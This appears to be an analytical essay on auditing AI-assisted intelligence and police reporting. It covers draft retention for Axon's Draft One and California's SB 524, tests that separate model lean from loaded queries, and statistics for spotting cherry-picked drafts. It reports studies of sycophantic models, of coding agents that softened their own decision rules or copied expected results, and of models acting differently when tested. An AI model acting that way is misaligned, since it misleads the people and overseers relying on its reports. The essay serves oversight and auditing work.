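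Another invented case shows what each record adds. A paper puts the chance of an active programme at 70 per cent. With only the text, an investigator can compare that figure only with the evidence. The log of queries shows that the analyst asked for "the evidence that the programme has resumed", which is suspicious but may have made no difference. The outputs show that the model's five drafts gave 46, 50, 52, 54 and 63 per cent. The analyst sent forward the 63 per cent draft, which is 10 points above the average of 53, and somebody later added 7 more. The edit history shows that the analyst raised the figure from 63 to 75 and the reviewer cut it to 70, so the net change of 7 points had hidden the analyst's increase of 12. Finally, the investigator reruns the model 200 times with the original query and 200 times with a neutral one. The original again averages 53 and the neutral one averages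 45, so the analyst's wording added about 8 points.

The steps of 8, 10 and 7 lead exactly from 45 to 70, but only the first measures how far its stage leaned, because the other two don't come from a comparison with a neutral version of the same stage. A neutral analyst might also have picked the draft at 63 because it was the best written. The records show that editing added 7 points, but a neutral editor might have added 3, which would mean the editing stage leaned by 4 points, or taken off 5, which would mean it leaned by 12.

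### Axon Draft One

In one well-documented case, a police reporting system left investigators with little more than the final text. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a written report. The officer selects the recording, states the type of incident and the severity of any charge, edits the draft and signs a statement that he has reviewed it. Police reports, like intelligence assessments, have readers with preferences, such as a prosecutor who wants a case that will hold up.

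In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, reported, based on public records and Axon's manuals, that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another records system and closed the window, the draft was lost. At a roundtable for police customers, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether it was possible to see later which parts the AI had suggested. He answered that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", and said Axon did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

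Axon pointed to its audit log. EFF obtained examples, and their entries on Draft One showed when an officer requested a draft, when the officer signed the statement, and when someone changed the settings, but none of the text. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure line in each such report, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 from about four months.

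EFF objected that if a report contained a false or biased passage, nobody could show whether the officer or the AI had written it. If an officer generated several drafts about the same incident, nobody could tell whether they had differed. In a year-end review, EFF said that an officer whose testimony contradicted his report could tell the court "the AI wrote that", and the other side would have great difficulty disproving it. An officer who really had overlooked the AI's mistake would also be unable to prove it.

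Belanger's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (2025), an article for Ars Technica, reports Axon's reply that it had copied existing practice, since police had long saved only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager had similarly said at the roundtable that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save each draft. This describes past practice fairly, but when an officer writes alone, it is clear whose words the report contains even without the drafts. EFF made this argument when it said that Draft One involves two parties and should produce two records.

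Keeping the two texts together long enough to compare them was also technically feasible. A document Axon issued that June (Axon, 2025) describes a project in which a language model compares Draft One's text with the report the officer submits, and Axon stores the assessments. These assessments are summaries made for the company's purposes, and a defence lawyer could not use them to find out who wrote a given sentence.

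### What California changed

California state senator Jesse Arreguín introduced SB 524 in February 2025. The version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required police to keep every draft of an AI-assisted report for as long as the final report. Legislators then narrowed the bill. According to the floor analysis in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), the final text requires agencies to keep only the first draft, defined as the narrative "produced solely by AI". Agencies must also keep an audit trail identifying who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm the facts. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and two county sheriffs' offices opposed it.

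The bill became law on 10 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 524*, 2025). When it was signed, EFF said that either Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save the drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it. Axon told the reporter Klein, whose story ran on the public broadcaster KQED, that it would comply.

The product has since changed, according to its documentation. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a feature for retaining original drafts, which the company attributes to new legislation. The guide dates the feature to December 2025 but still describes it in the future tense. It is available only in the United States and is off by default. If a department turns it on, administrators can download the text of each original draft, and the log records when anyone downloads or deletes one. Axon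 still doesn't save the edited versions. A lawyer can therefore see how the final report differs from the first draft, but not the order of the changes or whether the officer or a supervisor made each one.

Officers' own additions are a less obvious gap in the records. Before generating a draft, an officer can type or dictate details that the camera missed, and Draft One works them into the narrative. Axon logs that the officer added something but does not store the words. The audit trail that California requires does not cover them either, since it only has to identify the user and the footage. Suppose an officer types that the suspect reached for his waistband, and the sentence appears in the draft. Under the statute, that sentence would count as the work of AI alone. Anyone comparing the saved draft with the transcript will see that the sentence has no basis in the audio, but can't tell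 whether the model invented it or the officer supplied it.

An intelligence agency that kept its model's drafts but not the analysts' queries would run the same risk. If an analyst wrote "treat the new vehicles as a sign of renewed activity", that reading would appear in the saved draft as the model's finding. Keeping only the outputs can make laundering easier, because the record then looks like evidence that the idea came from the model.

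Axon's log does have one feature worth copying, which is that it records the incident type and charge level an officer enters with each request for a draft. Departments can block Draft One for certain kinds of incident, and the log lets an administrator see when an officer was refused a draft, changed the category and tried again. The final report would show only the second category. A log of an analyst's queries would likewise show that she had asked whether the programme was active, received "possibly", and asked again in different words.

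Past edits can also affect future drafts. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a planned feature that would learn an agency's habitual edits and apply them in advance. Axon limits this to style and formatting. But in an office where editors routinely remove hedges, similar software could learn to remove them too. The edit history would then not show those removals, because the model would have made them before an editor saw the draft. An investigator would need a dated copy of the learned rules along with the model's other instructions.

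### What the rules for intelligence and federal work require

The published American rules for intelligence analysis mostly concern the finished paper. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a research institute at Harvard, the 2004 law that reorganised the intelligence agencies called for someone to ensure that finished products are objective and independent of political considerations. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards. A reviewer can apply such standards to a finished text, but a paper could meet them even if its writer had started from whichever of five drafts the customer would like best.

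In Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence distinguishes citations that support a claim from optional ones that provide background. Analysts may not add background citations solely to show how much research they did. This rule presumably prevents padding, but it also means that readers cannot learn from the citations what the analyst looked at and left out.

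On 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a standard for citing public and commercial data, including AI services, Federal News Network reported. Babel Street, a company that sells software to intelligence agencies, reproduces the standard's example of a citation to a generative model, which names the platform and gives the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing. This is more than most academic journals ask for, and it would let any reader who checked the notes see a loaded query. But the standard covers open-source and commercial material, so it applies most clearly when an analyst uses a model's answer as a source. An analyst who has a model draft a paper from secret reports is using it as a co-author, and a citation to one prompt would not record any rejected drafts.

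According to The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national-security professionals, Ellis has said that CIA analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The open questions include how to distinguish a model's synthesis from human judgement. An agency that doesn't save drafts as they are written will struggle to make that distinction later.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies to federal agencies in general. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an output counts depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff circulate it, rely on it in a decision or save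 it in an agency system for official business. Results that nobody acts on are probably not records, and neither is a log of queries that an employee keeps only to refresh her memory. According to the memo, some products let users switch such logs off.

For the weapons-programme paper, the memo would probably allow the agency to delete the four unused drafts, because nobody acted on them. The chosen draft looks more like a record, since the agency relied on it. But the Archives also recognises "intermediary" records, which an agency uses to create a later record and may destroy once that record exists. An agency could therefore follow the guidance and keep only the final text.

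It could also keep much more. The memo leaves the decision mainly to each agency, with a reminder that agency policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress. In one of its examples, an agency keeps the prompts its staff used to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, in case it has to explain the search in court. An agency could make a similar case for keeping the prompts behind an assessment that reached the president.

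Other bodies have different rules on which records to keep. In its guidance, the U.S. Army (2025) tells owners of AI systems to capture the records those systems generate and extends their duties to prompts and AI-generated content. Seattle requires any generative AI tool it approves to allow the export of all prompts and outputs, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State. The National Archives of Australia (2026) is closer to its American counterpart. It does not expect agencies to keep every prompt, but wants prompts kept where a record would not make sense without them. By that test an agency should keep a loaded query, but an official applying the test would first have to notice that the query was loaded.

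### Whether logging drives the work out of sight

One drawback of keeping everything is that people think less freely when they expect someone to read their drafts. Good analysts try out ideas they don't believe. An analyst might ask a model for the strongest case that the programme is active in order to see how weak that case is, and in a log her request would look exactly like a loaded query. A sensible investigator would read the queries around it and check whether she also asked for the opposite case, but she can't be sure that whoever reviews the log will do this.

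She also has to consider who else might read the log. A log that could be used to identify an analyst who gave in to the adviser's view could also be used to identify the analyst who first wrote that the adviser was wrong. After Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, an analyst could reasonably fear being identified as a dissenter more than facing a hostile inspector. If officials allied with the customer can read the drafts, logging could lead analysts to conform, which is the behavior it is meant to detect.

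An analyst who doesn't trust the log can work around it. She can decide in conversation what the paper will argue, then type a neutral query and edit the result by hand to fit. The log is then misleading as well as incomplete, because it shows a neutral query when the real question favoured one answer. Secrecy rules limit her options, since she can't lawfully paste classified reports into a commercial chatbot at home, but she can still work out her argument on paper. The Army's guidance warns that the features that make AI systems quick and flexible can also help people get around records rules on a large scale. The Draft One case shows that fear of disclosure can keep an organisation from creating records, but it doesn't show how individual analysts would react.

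Some of this is avoidable. If the system saves everything automatically, nobody has to decide which drafts to keep, and saving them implies no suspicion. The agency can seal the logs, let an inspector general open them only for a named paper or a random sample, and delete them after a fixed period. The customer and the analysts' managers should have no access. A court can still order disclosure, as happened with records of ChatGPT use in a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants.

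An unlogged scratch area would give analysts more freedom, but they would also move their loaded queries there. A compromise is to record how many queries and outputs each analyst produces there without keeping the text. If an analyst generated forty drafts and brought one into the official system, an investigator would know that the analyst had plenty to choose from, but not whether she chose with the adviser in mind. The case for keeping the full text is stronger for a paper that may influence a decision about war.

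Even a complete log doesn't record what the analyst thought before her first query. If she never asks whether the equipment could be for making fertiliser, the log looks the same whether she avoided the question, didn't think of it, or already knew the answer. An agency can partly address this by giving the same evidence to several analysts who haven't heard the adviser's view and having each list the questions they would ask. If most of them list fertiliser and the original analyst never raised it, her paper has a real gap, but the agency still has to ask her why she left it out.

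## Telling a leaning model from a loaded query

Even a complete set of drafts does not show why the model wrote them. In the invented case above, the reruns averaged 53 per cent with the recorded query and 45 per cent with a neutral one. The 8-point difference may depend on the model as well as the analyst's wording, since a different model might have given 45 per cent for both queries. Several tests help to separate the two causes, and they work best in a fixed order.

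### The tests in order

The investigator first reruns the recorded query unchanged to learn how much the model's answers vary by chance. The figures in the five recorded drafts had a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. With only five answers to each query, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.3 × √(2/5), or 4 points, and a gap of 8 points could still have been due to chance. With 200 answers to each, the standard error is 0.6 points, and chance no longer plausibly explains the gap.

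Testing a change that should not matter also helps. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge the same military action differently when two countries swap roles. Rewording only the opening sentence of a prompt already changed the answers substantially, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points on a 15-point scale of unequal treatment. Without this comparison, an investigator may mistake a model's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the loaded wording.

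The next test removes everything that tells the model who the customer is or what she wants, including her name and title in the standing instructions and the analyst's remarks, such as "I think it's running again". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model's answer depended on how confident the user sounded and how authoritative the source was. In one experiment, first-person opinions swayed models more than third-person ones, so the analyst's remark may matter more than the customer's title.

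The investigator then reverses the cues and tells the model that the adviser considers the programme closed. If the answer rises with one version and falls with the other, the model is following her view. If it falls with both, the mention of a senior reader may be making the model more cautious. Even a model that follows her view is not necessarily sycophantic, because an adviser who reads secret reports may know something relevant. *BASIL* (2025) argues more generally that a user's stated belief can count as evidence. To check, the investigator can attribute the same view to an official who has the same access but will never see the paper. If the answer shifts just as much, the model is probably treating the view as information.

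After dealing with the cues, the investigator varies the wording of the query. One version asks "Is the programme active?" and another asks for "the evidence that the programme is still closed", the reverse of the analyst's request. Every version should end by asking for a probability, so that the answers can be compared. *SWAY* (2026) similarly asks one question under opposite presuppositions. *SyPS* (2026) uses eight versions of each prompt, including a neutral one and one that mentions that some people think the user may be wrong.

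The cues and the wording can reinforce each other, so it helps to test both the original and the neutral query with and without the adviser's name in the instructions. Suppose the original query averages 53 with the name and 49 without it, while the neutral query averages 45 with the name and 44 without it. The name then adds 4 points to the loaded query but only 1 to the neutral one, and with a standard error of 0.6, the 1-point difference could be due to chance. An investigator who tested the name only with the neutral query would wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

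Next, the investigator gives both queries to other models, with the same instructions and documents. Both queries are needed because a model that answers 53 to the loaded one might also answer 53 to the neutral one.

In the last test, the investigator checks whether the instructions and documents, already read for cues to the customer, give a fair picture of the evidence. If the analyst left out the intercepted budget, the investigator adds it and reruns the neutral query to see how much the omission mattered. If a document, such as a transcript of the adviser's interview, states the expected answer, the investigator reruns the query without it.

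Each pattern of results points to a likely source, and each has at least one other explanation.

| Result | Likely source | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cues lowers the figure, whatever the wording | The model adjusts to what it reads about the customer | Her view carried real information |
| Neutral wording lowers the figure, but removing the cues does not | A loaded query, to which this model yields | The new wording asks a different question |
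| Removing the cues lowers the figure only when the query is loaded | An interaction between the two | Chance, if the runs are few |
| Neither change lowers the figure, but other models give a lower one | This model's training | The other models are wrong, or lean the other way |
| Adding an omitted document lowers the figure | The choice of documents | A neutral analyst might have left it out too |
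| Nothing lowers the figure | The evidence supports it | All the models share a lean |

### Ten points in one model, three in another

A loaded query biases the answer only if the model goes along with its slant, so the query's effect always depends partly on the model. This is the main difficulty in telling the two apart, and the second row of the table doesn't show it.

Suppose that two models, A and B, both answer 45 per cent to the neutral query. The loaded query raises A's average to 55 and B's to 48, and nothing in the context mentions the customer. An analyst who habitually words queries this way shifts the answer by 10 points in an office that uses A, and by 3 in an office that uses B. Should the extra 7 points be attributed to the analyst's wording or to model A?

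The analyst seems responsible for the shift, because rewording the query in the first office removes all 10 points. But the model also seems responsible, because keeping the query and replacing A with B removes 7. Both observations are correct, and the 7 points come from the interaction between the loaded query and a model as pliable as A. The Shapley value would split them evenly, but only by convention. The figure of 7 also depends on using B for comparison. If A were compared with a third model that the query did not move at all, the joint effect would be 10 points, and there is no agreed standard for how far a model ought to yield.

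In both offices, the customer's preference entered the analysis through the query. Model A had no information about the adviser and amplified a preference that the analyst supplied. That makes A a poor tool for an analyst with a preference, but A is not an entry point as long as queries leaning either way shift its answers equally.

The mirror-image query tests this condition. If "the evidence that the programme is still closed" lowers A's answer from 45 to 35, the model follows whatever wording it gets. If it lowers the answer only to 42, A moves 10 points toward the official line but only 3 points away from it. The model then has a lean that the neutral query did not reveal, and some of the 10 points would come from its training.

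A manager can fix the problem by training the analyst or by changing the model. The analyst is responsible for the wording, and whoever chose model A is responsible for that choice if they knew or could have known how it performs. If an office knows about A's 10 points and keeps the model because the adviser likes its drafts, her preference has also entered through procurement, and rerunning a query will not detect this.

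An answer that hardly changes under a loaded query may reflect sound judgement or insensitivity to evidence, so B is not necessarily the better model. *SWAY* therefore includes a check that models still respond to real evidence. In the example, adding a second intercept that mentions new funding should change B's answer more than the loaded query did.

The model is also right to yield in part. An analyst who asks for the evidence that the programme has resumed should get it. The model goes wrong if it also raises its estimate, or if it implies that this is all the relevant evidence. The averages would not show the second fault, because B's probability could stay near 45 while its text left out the budget. The paper would lean once the analyst pasted that text in.

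### Presuppositions, beliefs and requests

Real models differ by at least as much as the invented pair. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote almost 55,000 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics, varying the wording but not the facts of each case. Some questions named the right answer ("Is this a courts question?"), and others named a wrong one. In the multiple-choice format, Mistral 7B was right 87.9 per cent of the time when the question named the right answer and 27.5 per cent when it named a wrong one, a difference of 60 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3 and 61.0 per cent, a difference of 6 points.

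Kim and colleagues also compared slanting the question itself with attaching a slanted premise to a neutral question, as in "What is the answer, based on" followed by a fact that points the wrong way. The nine models were right 28 to 61 per cent of the time when the question was slanted, 67 to 85 per cent when only the premise was, and 35 to 59 per cent when both were. A misleading premise therefore made little difference once the question was slanted. This gives an investigator a reason to reword the question itself as well as delete the sentences around it.

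But the comparison may make the premises look better than they are. The models scored 55 to 62 per cent on the plain neutral question, and every one did better with a misleading premise, probably because the premises supplied some useful information along with the slant. The test was also limited to nine open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which had to answer in a few words without reasoning first.

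An analyst can also tell the model what somebody believes, or ask it to support that belief. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues separated the two in *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026). They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and ran each one ten times on six models. Every prompt stated a belief and included a yes-or-no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the belief. Because the prompts came in opposite pairs, a model that ignored the user would score 50 per cent on both measures.

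When the prompt asked for support or challenge, the share of answers that complied ranged from 59 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro), with GPT-5 Nano, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B in between. When the prompt only stated the belief, the share that agreed with the user ranged from 47 per cent (Llama) to 57 per cent (Qwen). Even on the triangle, 75 per cent of answers followed the request. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high made no consistent difference in the three models with that setting.

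These figures probably overstate how far a request changes a model's judgement. A model can reasonably read "focus on reasons and evidence that challenge my own view" as an instruction to argue one side, and give its yes or no as part of the argument. Belief alone had a statistically significant effect on four of the ten topics, but the tests treated ten runs of one prompt as ten independent answers, which makes small effects look more certain than they are.

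Belief and request also differ when models carry out a whole analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts a dataset and a hypothesis to test, such as that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They used three datasets, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) and five personas, for a total of 4,946 runs. One persona was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true and was told that a manuscript depended on the result. The other two were told to search for supporting analyses, and the stronger version of this instruction ended with "I DONT CARE HOW".

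Depending on the dataset, runs with the strongest instruction to search for confirmation found the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than runs with the sceptical persona. The sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly. A stated belief, even with a manuscript at stake, therefore affected the results much less than an instruction to search for confirmation. A separate AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs with such an instruction and about a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

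The 34 to 66 point difference is of limited use to an investigator for two reasons. It measures the distance between two extremes, so the distance from a neutral prompt is smaller. And the personas that searched for confirmation had an almost entirely new prompt, which recommended one-sided tests, advised against adverse checks and described the task as a stress test. An analyst who merely leans toward an adviser would not write such a prompt. The result shows what models will do on request, but it is little evidence of how they respond to a phrase like "the evidence that the programme has resumed".

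Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined where in an analysis a prompt takes effect. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT 5.5), 20 times for each prompt to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the researchers told the agents that they believed the hypothesis, the agents fitted different statistical models, but the average estimate hardly changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 5 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. These increases could be chance.

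Another prompt told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but the number of its runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose from 3 to 5 out of 20. The same request raised the share of runs declaring support by 80 percentage points in one agent and 10 in the other, much as the loaded query affected models A and B unequally.

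The researchers trace Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients had to be negative and statistically significant. With the request for confirmation, 8 plans did, and the number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 to 2. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because by the paper's counts Claude Code declared support in none of the 11 neutral runs that had a rule and in at least 6 of the 8 that had one under the request. The researchers found that it had softened the rule in three runs. In others, it may have ignored the rule or chosen analyses that satisfied it.

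The key judgement in an intelligence assessment corresponds to the verdict. A model could describe the vehicles, the purchases and the budget fairly and still write "likely" in the key judgement. An investigator should therefore compare the evidence in the reruns separately from the conclusions.

The documents given to a model can matter as much as the wording of the query. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) to reproduce published results from the original data and code. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because something was missing, and the right answer was to say so. With only the data and code, both agents got all ten right in all three runs. When the researchers attached the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3 per cent and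 Codex's to 90, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. When the researchers also asked the agents to look for results that matched the paper, Claude Code scored 70 per cent and Codex 60.

They conclude that the request made both agents worse. They correctly compare Codex's score of 60 with the 90 it scored with the paper attached. But they compare Claude Code's 70 with the 100 it scored without the paper, so they blame the request for a drop that the paper had already caused. Measured against the scores with the paper attached, the request lowered Codex's score by 30 points and did not lower Claude Code's. Claude Code's apparent gain of 6.7 points amounts to two of the thirty answers per condition. An investigator could make the same mistake by blaming an analyst's wording for an effect of the adviser's interview, which was among the attached files.

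### Why the results differ

Differences between the prompts explain much of the disagreement. In the experiments on belief, the user stated a view and asked an open question, and most models' answers shifted little. A request to support a view changes the task, and models are trained to do the task they are given. A question with a presupposition falls between the two. It requests nothing improper, but it suggests one answer, which the small models in *Framing QA* often accepted.

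Stated views can still have a large effect. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about twenty personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement that Luna was the better name by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. This need not contradict Adas and colleagues, because an owner's preference is a good reason to favour a cat's name but not to change one's mind about triangles. Whether a foreign weapons programme is active is more like the question about triangles, although it is less clear-cut when an adviser has her own sources.

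It also matters how tightly the evidence constrains the answer. No reasonable regression could find a large effect in the immigration data, which constrained the agents' estimates. The verdict was less constrained, and it changed. Miao and colleagues did get different estimates from agents with different beliefs, but each of those agents searched through a hundred analyses and reported one. A judgement based on mixed intelligence is about as loosely constrained as the verdict was. An agency could constrain it more by writing down beforehand what evidence would justify "likely", though Claude Code's runs suggest that a rule helps only if somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

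It is not clear that more capable models are less easily swayed by a prompt. In *Framing QA*, the larger models of each family resisted misleading questions more consistently. But *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that more capable models were more susceptible in analytical work. It attributes this to their ability to infer what a user wants, which lets them respond to hints that a simpler model would miss. It adds that a model may resist a belief stated outright but still shift its conclusions when the prompt draws attention to a goal. The two findings are compatible if size helps with questions that have a right answer and hurts with questions of judgement, but nobody has tested both on the same models. Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these studies, so an agency would have to run the tests on the model it uses.

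### What can spoil the tests

The neutral query is the hardest part to get right, because a rewording that seems neutral can change the question. Parikh measured the effect of adding "right?" to a statement against three neutral versions of the question. The tag lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", by 1 point when the prompt also named the alternative, and by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" These differences came mostly from the neutral questions, to which the models answered yes 48, 31 and 71 per cent of the time, respectively. An investigator who used only one of them could report that leading questions greatly reduce the models' agreement or that they have almost no effect.

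Neutral wording is also hard to find in the weapons case. "Could the programme be active?" invites a yes, and "Has the programme resumed?" assumes that it once stopped, though both look as neutral as "Is the programme active?" It is safer to have several people who don't know the case write neutral versions, and to report the range of results. The investigator can also compare the loaded query with its mirror image, which requires no neutral version. If the answers average 53 and 41, the change in wording shifts the model's answer by 12 points, but this doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the analyst's query.

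Testing a model with questions framed in only one direction can miss a lean. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) defines framing disparity as a model's bias under positive wording minus its bias under negative wording. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, eight small open models showed on average about twice as much bias under negative wording as under positive. An audit using only positively worded questions would have understated their bias.

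The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the original run. Three of Parikh's 106 models became unavailable before he could finish his tests. Rerunning the original query gives some warning of an update, because an unchanged model should produce answers similar to the recorded drafts. But an average of five drafts has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a change of 3 or 4 points would go unnoticed. An agency that runs a model on its own machines can keep the old version. Other agencies can run a fixed set of test queries every week and store the answers, which would at least show when the model's behaviour changed.

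Cues can also remain in earlier parts of a conversation. The analyst may have written on Monday that the adviser is sure the programme is running, then asked a neutral question on Tuesday in the same session. Removing the adviser's name from the instructions and Tuesday's query would leave Monday's remark in place. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that earlier exchanges often make models more sycophantic, and argues that the design of a system's memory can also affect this. A fresh session removes the remark, but it also removes any evidence the analyst pasted in on Monday. The investigator should instead restore the whole conversation and edit out only the remark, then check whether the product carries details between sessions.

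Comparing models cannot reveal a lean that all of them share. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every language model it examined gave users more considerations in favour of their choice than against it. If an investigator swapped one of these models for another, the two answers might agree and both be too favourable to the user's choice. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analysts, because models learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways.

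*Poli-Bias* suggests a way to look for one kind of shared lean. Abboud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China on pairs of countries, some rivals, some without recent conflict and some fictional. A model has learned nothing about a fictional country, so any uneven treatment of the fictional pairs reflects its ordinary inconsistency. All seven models treated real rivals less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on the 15-point scale. An investigator could give the model the weapons evidence with an invented country's name in place of the real one. If the answer falls from 45 to 38, something the model associates with the real country accounts for the 7 points. The source may be years of official accusations in its training text, or well-founded information that this government has lied about such programmes before. Somebody has to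 examine the country's record to decide which.

Finally, a model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. A bare question that ends in "Reply with only Yes or No" does not look like an analyst's working session. Parikh found that many newer models resist "right?" but still agree with the same preference when the user states it plainly, and that nearly all agree more with a tentative "maybe?". He warns that if developers have trained models against such requests, a fixed test will make the problem look solved. Bertran and colleagues announced a stress test in their confirmation-seeking prompts, which may instead have led the models to comply more than they would in ordinary work.

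The best protection is to keep the original session intact, including its full instructions, documents and clumsy phrasing, and to change one thing at a time. The investigator can also vary the wording of the tests between audits, so that a model trained to pass last year's version has no advantage. Neither measure guarantees that the model behaves under examination as it did for the analyst. If the unchanged rerun gives answers very different from the recorded drafts, the investigator cannot tell from the averages whether the cause is an update, missing context or the test itself, and should not attribute the difference to the analyst.

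## Detecting selection among the model's outputs

Rerunning a query many times shows what the model writes on average, but the customer reads a paper developed from one draft that somebody chose. That choice can bias the paper even if the model is unbiased and the query is neutral.

Suppose the neutral query about the weapons programme produces drafts whose estimates average 45 per cent and vary normally with a standard deviation of 8 points. The analyst asks five times and always sends forward the draft the adviser would like most, which is the one with the highest estimate. The highest of five such estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice adds about 9.3 points (8 × 1.163) and the paper starts from about 54 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the chosen draft would have no reason to object, because each draft is defensible by itself and about one in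 eight of the model's drafts would give a figure at least that high.

The shift grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 4.5 points for two to 12.3 for ten and 17.3 for forty. It also depends on how much the drafts vary. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five adds only 2.3. An agency could lower the model's temperature to leave the analyst less to choose from, but the analyst would also see less of the model's uncertainty.

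### Ranking the chosen draft

An inspector who has all the drafts can rank them by how much the customer would welcome each one, and note where the chosen draft falls. In the weapons case, the inspector can rank them by their stated probability. If the drafts give no such figure, people who know the customer's view but not which draft was chosen can rank them.

In the invented case with drafts at 46, 50, 52, 54 and 63 per cent, the analyst chose the most welcome, the 63. This would happen one time in five even if the choice had nothing to do with how welcome each draft was, so a single paper shows very little.

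A series of papers is more informative. Suppose an analyst wrote eight reports, had five drafts for each, and took the most welcome one in six of them. The probability of doing so at least six times by chance is

28 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8 + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0012.

Counting only how often an analyst picks the most welcome draft misses a more careful analyst who always picks the second most welcome. That habit still adds about 4 points with the spread assumed above. The inspector can catch it by ranking each chosen draft among the five, from 1 for the least welcome to 5 for the most, and averaging the ranks across reports. If the analyst picked drafts at random, the expected average would be 3, and the probability of an average of 4 or more over eight reports would be about 0.03.

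Eight reports are too few to reliably detect a moderate habit of choosing the most welcome draft. For significance at the 5 per cent level, the analyst must have chosen that draft in at least five of the eight reports, and an analyst who chooses it half the time has only a 36 per cent chance of doing so. With twenty reports the threshold is eight, and he has an 87 per cent chance of reaching it.

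The inspector can make the same mistake he is looking for. If he checks 200 analysts with eight reports each, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will show six out of eight by luck. He should decide whose reports to examine before he sees any ranks, or allow for the number of people he checked.

An analyst may also keep asking the model until she gets a welcome answer, without comparing drafts side by side. The number of drafts will then vary from paper to paper, and the chosen one will usually be the last. An inspector can use the order of the drafts to check whether she was more likely to stop after a welcome answer than after an unwelcome one.

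### Whether the welcome draft was better

The figure of 0.0012 assumes that an analyst without a preference would choose a draft at random, but a good analyst looks for the draft that handles the evidence best. If the drafts most welcome to the customer were also the best ones, choosing them six times out of eight was good judgement.

To test this, the inspector can give all the drafts, in random order, to raters who don't know who the customer is, what she wants or which draft went forward. Suppose the raters judge the most welcome draft to be the best half the time. An analyst who chose purely on quality would then have a 0.14 probability of choosing it at least six times out of eight, so the record would no longer be suspicious. If the raters prefer it only one time in five, the probability remains 0.0012.

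The ratings also show how large the effect is. If the analyst chose the draft at 63 per cent and the raters prefer the one at 54, the analyst's choice added 9 points, whereas it added none if the raters also prefer the 63. In a single paper the difference may only reflect the raters' taste, so the average over many papers is a better measure.

Raters can be biased too. Some will have seen the adviser's interview, so it helps to change the country's name and any other detail that identifies the case. Raters may also prefer confident prose. If the drafts that please the adviser are the confident ones, a choice made to please the adviser will look like a choice based on quality. Scoring the use of evidence separately from the style reduces this problem. When the raters find no difference in quality, a consistent choice of the draft the adviser would welcome is harder to explain without the adviser's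 preferences.

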